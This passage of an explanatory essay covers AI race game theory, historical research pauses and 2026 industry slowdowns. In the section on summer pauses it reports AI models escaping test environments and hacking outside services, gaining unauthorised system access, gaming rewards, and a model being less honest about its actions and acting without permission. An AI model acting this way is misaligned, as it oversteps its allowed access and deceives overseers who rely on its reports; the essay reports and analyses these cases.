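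In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Biologists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. For riskier work, scientists had to use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

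The pause lasted only about seven months, and the scientists had a clear way to end it. It covered particular experiments rather than all of genetics, and a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. Laboratory workers also had reason to be careful because they would be the first to fall ill.

Biologists are now trying to stop a danger much earlier. Many of the molecules of life, such as proteins and DNA, come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror cells, warned of this in *Science*. They thought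 such a bacterium was at least ten years away, and asked scientists not to try to make one and funders not to pay for the work.

Little would be lost by stopping at this stage, because no company depends on mirror bacteria, and the authors did not object to making single mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Scientists disagree about which later steps towards a mirror cell are safe. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help drug researchers but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. The effort is too recent to count as a success.

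### Withholding a discovery without stopping the research

AI companies faced a different choice in 2026, when their models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two encryption-related algorithms. Neither attack affected a system in use, so the company could publish them at little risk. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that Anthropic was more careful in November. The company privately shared new findings about lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, before publishing them. Knodel thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

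On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause in the research, but they supported the government's call for a faster move to newer standards without these weaknesses and planned to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

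This is differential technological development on a small scale, since the aim is for the defence to spread before the attack does. Secrecy helps only for a limited time. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too. If somebody else would find the same weakness in 12 months and a bank needs 18 months to replace its systems, the bank is exposed for six months. Replacing them within 12 months would remove that gap.

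Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research itself. She says that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is sound for cryptography, because the weaknesses already exist and stopping the search would leave them for an attacker to find.

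Her argument is much weaker for superintelligence. Capability researchers would create the danger rather than discover an existing one, and if they all stopped, there would be no superintelligence to defend against. Her point about containment still applies, because a developer that stops on its own cannot make the others stop.

Companies can also keep capability methods private to avoid helping their competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report. There is less reason to keep safety methods private, since every developer needs them. The choice is harder for methods with large spillover. A company could share such a method with other developers' safety teams without publishing it, though those developers might use it to build stronger models.

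### Which conditions for restraint AI meets

Training the most capable AI models costs billions of dollars, so only a few laboratories work at the frontier, as was the case in genetics in 1974. A small group could therefore agree to postpone a line of research. But other developers can catch up later at lower cost, so a long delay would require more of them to join the agreement.

Heads of leading AI companies have called for slower development, but people disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, and many researchers expect to correct problems as they arise. People also expect enormous benefits from AI, so waiting means giving up far more than it does with mirror bacteria.

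In 1974 biologists could list the experiments to avoid, but a clear line is harder to find in AI research because the same training run can make a system both safer and more capable. Gan notes that outsiders can detect how much computing power a company uses more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. The nearest equivalent to the 1974 list might be a ban on letting an AI system design and train its successor without human help. That is a specific and frightening experiment, but companies are approaching it gradually by giving AI a little more of the work each month, and they could reach it without ever deciding to run it.

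AI most lacks a funder with both the power and the motive to enforce restraint. The National Institutes of Health could withdraw a laboratory's grant, and it gained nothing if the laboratory broke the rules. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, who mostly pay for more capable models, so a developer that holds back alone risks losing that money to a competitor that does not. A charity can fund safety research, but it has no grant to withdraw from a company that spends billions of dollars of its own.

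## Why each developer keeps racing when all might prefer to slow down

A developer may fear losing investors and customers if it slows down, and its competitors share that fear. Researchers use simple mathematical models to study how much danger this adds. Many build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### How cutting corners wins the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

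Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival succeeding. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to make up for its lower capability by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its AI then succeeds with a probability of almost s − d, and it values that success at 1. Overtaking therefore pays if

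s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can keep its position only if its safety is at most d/e. If it is more careful than that, the laggard gains by being less careful and wins.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

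When e is 0.5, both teams would be better off if they agreed on complete safety. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.5. When e is 1, the laggard gets nothing either way and has no reason to agree.

Sharing the prize lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers who promise to give away part of any extreme profits. If the winner had to give its rival a quarter of the prize, enmity (e) would fall from 1 to about 0.67, and a developer with a lead of 0.3 could raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.45.

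### Why knowing more about rivals can add danger

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
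|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowing other teams' capabilities. Suppose two hostile teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the leader sees that it is near the top of the range, expects to win, and chooses a safety level of 0.95. If the leader learns that its rival is only 0.1 behind, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises from 5% to 90%.

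Knowing a rival's capability can also make a race safer. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.6 when it knows only its own capability, but 1 when it also knows its rival's. Average risk still rises with this knowledge because two strong teams are often close in capability, whereas a weak team can win only if every team is weak. Average risk falls instead when skill counts for little and enmity is low. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

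All these figures assume that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a number m for how decisive a lead is. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. Cutting corners gains little when luck largely decides the race, so teams take fewer risks. In one example with high enmity, the race is more dangerous when teams know their rivals' capabilities than when they don't, but only if m is above about 6. Nobody has measured m for AI, so we can't use the model to settle whether frontier developers should publish their progress.

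Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each team's precautions then protect its rival too, so each team has less reason to take them. If both teams' precautions matter equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither team knows its own capability, they may choose as little as half the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

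### When developers spend safety gains on speed

A safety breakthrough might not make the world safer if developers use it to go faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this possibility by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues. For example, a breakthrough might cut the risk of disaster to 5% at the current speed of a company that accepts a 10% risk. If the company can still gain an advantage by going faster, it may speed up until the risk is 10% again. If it is already going as fast as it practically can, the risk stays at 5%.

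Small safety advances reduce risk most reliably when companies are least careful, because those companies are already at full speed and can't respond by going faster. With fairly careful companies, only large advances are sure to help. In rare cases in the model, an advance raises the total risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect in a scenario with three racing companies and a 75% probability of catastrophe. Requiring each company to give safety research 25% of its computing power, instead of 5%, lowers the probability only to 54%. A common limit on the share used for capability research would lower it to about 4%. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that helping a safety-conscious developer, for instance with subsidies, does not reliably improve safety when its competitors care almost as much about safety.

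### When rules help and when they hurt

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a race needs rules at all. In their model, a team that ignores safety moves v times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. Over time, teams that all ignore safety reach prizes v times as often and keep a share 1 − p of them. As a group, they do better than careful teams if v(1 − p) > 1, or

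p < 1 − 1/v

Each team's own incentive is different. A careful team shares the prize when it meets another careful team and gets nothing when it meets a reckless one. A reckless team shares with other reckless teams and takes everything from careful ones. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, being careful pays only if 1/2 > (3/2)v(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of a setback keeps teams careful without any rules. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would be better off if they were careful, but the race pushes them to be reckless, so rules help. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think rules do harm by delaying the benefits. When the final prize is very far off, teams care more about everyday earnings, and careful strategies can do well without rules.

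The 33% threshold is far too high for superintelligence because the model includes only the racing teams' losses, and a catastrophe would also kill people who never entered the race. If the loss to those people were nine times the value of the prize, the threshold would fall to about 3%.

### Two kinds of trap

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by building whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this is true only when the risk is low. In its model, two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If both build, they have equal chances of winning, and the winner's machine may then cause a disaster. The table shows one developer's average payoff if winning is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −9:

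| What happens | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer builds | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At a 5% risk, each developer does better by building, whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, each does best by matching its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both developers would prefer that neither built, but each will build if it expects the other to.

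In this example, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster reaches 10%. That threshold would be 1% if a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it were exactly as bad as winning is good. A commenter pointed out that the leader of a company might see winning as an escape from ageing and death. Winning could be worth so much to such a person that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma even at high risks.

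In a stag hunt, a developer's best choice depends on how likely its rival is to hold back. If the risk of disaster is 20%, holding back is better when the rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If the risk is 12%, that likelihood has to be above 81%. A developer that fears disaster and wants everyone to stop can therefore still rationally keep building.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to race against their own interests as the number of competitors grows. With enough firms, all of them race even though each expects to lose by building AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the paper's model, giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer when there are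 few firms and more dangerous when there are many. The paper also finds that one firm can slow the others by credibly committing to more safety, because a slower rival reduces the pressure on everyone.

Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one company. In his scenario, the period of rapid progress, which lasted 18 months in his earlier models, would last 69 months if all three companies followed a common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down too, but not as much. Competition for first place accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in risk, and the rest comes from each company ignoring some of the danger it creates for the others. But Gan set the strength of competition to reproduce the 18-month pace, so his results are not evidence that real companies race this hard.

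Companies that can observe and respond to each other have a better chance of avoiding a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. For example, profits might grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research that advances at half their top speed. Racing then earns them more only if the disaster rate it creates is below 10% a year.

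Each firm may still be tempted to race while the other holds back, so what they do depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, and when it is high, only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can then build a larger lead before the other reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals often increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond afterwards. Openness is more useful when a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, because this gives the rival a reason not to speed up.

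### Races between people and between AI agents

These models assume that players calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved their company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then lose everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

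Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. The temptation to choose Unsafe was still strong, because a single Unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize from an opponent who always chose Safe.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that those with more appetite for risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then searched for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their opponents. If the two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher after the opponent chose Unsafe.

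The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was ahead tended to play more safely, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment shows how risk-taking can spread between rivals, but because players risked only their own winnings, it doesn't show how people act when one player's mistake would destroy both.

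Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. People also varied far more from one another than copies of any one model did.

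These figures do not show which AI models would be careful in a real race. In a check of how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Presenting the same game differently could also change its choices. The models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but the check did not cover them.

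### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer may launch a dangerous system even if every developer wants only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best.

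Five developers might each be able to launch a superintelligence that is too dangerous, and each might have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

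Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. If the five developers launched only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 41% to less than 1%. But the rule helps only if they make different mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong 10% of the time, with or without a vote.

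*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many forces, such as loyalty, the wish to conform and the punishment of dissenters, already hold people back from acting alone. More pressure to conform could therefore stop good ideas as well as bad ones. This worry is reasonable for ordinary disagreements but weaker for the launch of a superintelligence, because investors reward whoever goes first and nobody could undo a mistake.

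### How real developers differ from the models

The heads of AI companies probably think human extinction would be much worse than losing to a competitor, which corresponds to low enmity in the race model. The payoffs in the table of building and holding back correspond to e = 0.2, since a rival's success is four-fifths of the way from a disaster to one's own success. With two teams, µ = 2 and known capabilities, the average risk of disaster is then about 10%, compared with 42% for e = 1. But the race is still dangerous when rivals are close, as today's leading developers often are. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader's safety is 0.25.

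Developers also disagree about the risk. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". With the payoffs used above, a developer who believes the risk is 20% would hold back if its rival did, but one who believes it is 5% would build anyway. If these two developers compete, the more worried one has to expect its rival to build, so it builds too.

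Each developer may also believe it is the more careful one. If a company thinks its own system has a 10% risk and its rival's has a 30% risk, hurrying to win looks like a safety measure, even if the hurry raises its own risk to 15%. If the rival reasons the same way, both companies hurry and both systems become more dangerous.

The race models treat teams as separate, but people and money move between the companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it. An investor with equal stakes in two companies has no reason to care which one wins, so shared ownership should lower enmity. Staff who change employers bring knowledge of their old company's progress. That knowledge may help rivals trust each other, or it may encourage a company to try to overtake a rival it learns is close.

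Some developers may value safety for its own sake and refuse to go below a certain level, whatever their rivals do. This helps even if the careful developer is behind. In the first example, with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, a laggard that never lets its safety fall below 0.5 cannot overtake a leader whose safety is 0.8, so the probability of disaster falls from 70% to 20%. Such a standard protects people only if the leader believes the laggard will keep to it under pressure.

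### Whether talk of a race creates one

If developers are in a stag hunt, whether they race depends partly on what they believe about each other. At a 20% risk, each should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If constant talk of an unstoppable race lowers that estimate from 60% to 30%, building becomes the better choice. The rival sees this and builds too, so the prediction comes true. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh among the work warning that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. Officials might then accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems intolerable.

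The missile race of the 1950s shows how a false belief can have this effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own arsenal. When the United States learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The two countries were hostile and would probably have built missiles anyway, so the mistake explains only part of the build-up.

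In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible. He also thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. If the risk is high enough that each company would prefer to stop as long as the others did, the situation is a stag hunt, and that assurance could be enough to stop them.

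Developers also have a financial incentive to move fast. AI stocks fell in September 2026 after heads of leading companies called for slower development, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. A developer that was certain its rivals would slow down too could still expect to lose money by slowing down. If it also thought the risk of disaster was low, it would have reason to break an agreement that everyone else was keeping.

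## Getting companies to slow down together

A company that distrusts its rivals can still slow down alone, or promise to slow down if they do. Companies can also agree on common limits, or ask for a law that binds them all. In 2026 frontier developers paused or delayed their own work several times and spoke in favour of shared limits and new laws, but by early December they had not announced a binding limit that applied to more than one of them.

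### Promises made before 2026

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. In the race model, a team that would rather help a rival than beat it has an enmity of zero, so the leader can choose complete safety. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one did. Saying yes would mean giving up its own chance to build AGI first.

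In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the open letter that Amodei later said made little sense. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who set up his own AI company the same month. No frontier developer announced a pause in response. Altman replied that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet.

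The proposed limit would have held back OpenAI and left less advanced companies free to catch up, so OpenAI had the least reason to agree. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, but they named no test for whether the rules were good enough for training to resume.

Later that year, companies began to tie pauses to what their models could do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In December, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, under which it would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind followed with a similar framework in 2024. These policies avoid Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, because a company would stop only once researchers had a dangerous model to study.

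All three companies then weakened their promises. In 2025 Google DeepMind made its safeguards partly dependent on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training even if other developers did not. Firstpost quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

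A promise that lapses when a rival misbehaves protects the company that makes it, but it makes everyone's safety depend on the least careful developer. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one drops a safeguard and the others follow. Kaplan had a point, because a company that stops alone can lose its lead without making anyone safer. But Anthropic paused parts of its training anyway within about six months of dropping its commitment.

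### From the July statement to OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow down automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to use it. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

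John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. If the companies are in a stag hunt, each will slow down only when it expects the others to, so it helps if they can all see who has signed. But the signatures are better evidence of what researchers want than of what boards and investors will accept.

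Nolan writes that a series of incidents prompted the statement. In the best known, also in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in to investigate, concluded that the models were trying to get a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term plan.

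In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the work had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

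OpenAI's other reason, besides the incident, was that on 7 August it had decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of the work but let other Astra training continue under stricter controls. So the threshold probably had some effect, but OpenAI was still writing the rules for this level at the time, and it decided for itself when to resume.

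Anthropic at first saw no need for a similar pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position was that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require one. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to examine its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident soon afterwards.

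Anthropic had also slowed down before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Researchers later trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what such flaws can do. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The freeze was therefore probably worthwhile. It may also have been easier to justify than a pause for the public's benefit, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product.

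Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", which ad hoc decisions can't provide. An anonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI hoped that next time companies would slow down before losing control of anything.

### Amodei's plan and the autumn

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In January he had still considered it practically impossible to slow down, because authoritarian countries would carry on, Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he was now worried that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly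 in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei asked for pacing, which he explicitly said does not mean halting training. The responses were warmer than those to the 2023 letter. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Musk and other industry leaders agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Most of this support was for the general idea of slowing down, since nobody had proposed a specific pace. President Trump objected,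 and later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again around 25 September and resumed on 1 October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

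OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks alone. According to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was also less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI gave up a product customers would have paid for, which is stronger evidence of restraint than an endorsement. But it planned to move on to safer versions of even more capable models, so it was not slowing capability research itself.

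On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next models, though no accident had forced it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies have to slow down enough to steer safely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company postponed the start of the main training from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. It was also moving more than 100 staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. Whenever it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model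 to help build successors.

Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. He wants a federal law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The White House had already backed embedded evaluators in an accord that autumn.

The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want laboratories to agree on these limits and to show that safeguards are sufficient before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would be "evolving", which Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls a fancy way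 of saying there are none in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. That is too dismissive of the second demand, because a company that had to prove its safeguards worked before each step could fail to do so. But a limit doesn't restrain laboratories that can move it whenever they reach it, so the proposal's effect depends on who sets the steps and who judges the proof.

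| 2026 | What companies did | What they only endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| July | No announced slowdown | An international effort to build tools for pacing |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training | Coordinated pacing across the industry |
| September | OpenAI paused its most advanced training for about a week and cancelled a release | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress |
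| November | Anthropic delayed its next models, adopted a 14-day wait and moved staff to safety | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and limits on superintelligence |

Each of the pauses and delays in the middle column was one company's own decision, which it could reverse without asking anyone.

### What six weeks and 14 days can achieve

A six-week delay is short compared with the waits in Bostrom's timing models. If the probability of catastrophe is 50%, six more weeks of safety research lower it to 49.4% when k, the rate of safety progress, is 0.1, and to about 47% when k is 0.5. Even if research removed 70% of the risk a year, the fastest rate in his scenarios, six weeks would lower the probability only to 43.5%. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, even though everyone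 else gains little from it.

The staff transfer could matter more. A hundred people would add a sixth to the 600 technical safety researchers McAleese counted worldwide in 2025, although some of the people Anthropic transfers will work on security and misuse. If the transferred staff stay in their new roles, their work will continue after the delay ends.

The 14-day wait loses little work today. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, waiting 14 days to use it loses about three days' worth of work, and waiting 90 days loses 18. But the loss grows as self-improvement speeds up. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same waits would lose 14 and 90 days' worth.

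A wait also rules out the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, in which the gaps between generations keep getting shorter. If each generation needs the help of the last, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, however clever the models become. Twenty-six is still far too many for people to study properly, so the longer wait would be much more useful. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation shows how much pressure companies are under from investors and rivals.

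### Stopping together after a failed test

A company that pauses alone pays for its own honesty. If it is two months ahead, finds a danger and stops for three months, it ends up a month behind. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a remedy in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which one company's failed test makes all of them stop the relevant work. Their procedure has five steps, illustrated here with invented numbers:

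1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Suppose they agree that a model fails if it escapes from a sealed computer in more than 2 of 100 attempts. The leading company's new model escapes in 9.
2. That company stops training the model and any larger one, and stops its staff from using it. Small experiments needed to study the problem continue.
3. Within two days it tells the other developers what the model did, without revealing how it trained the model. They stop training comparable models and run the same test on their own.
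4. The developers work out how the escapes happened, then build stronger barriers and monitoring.
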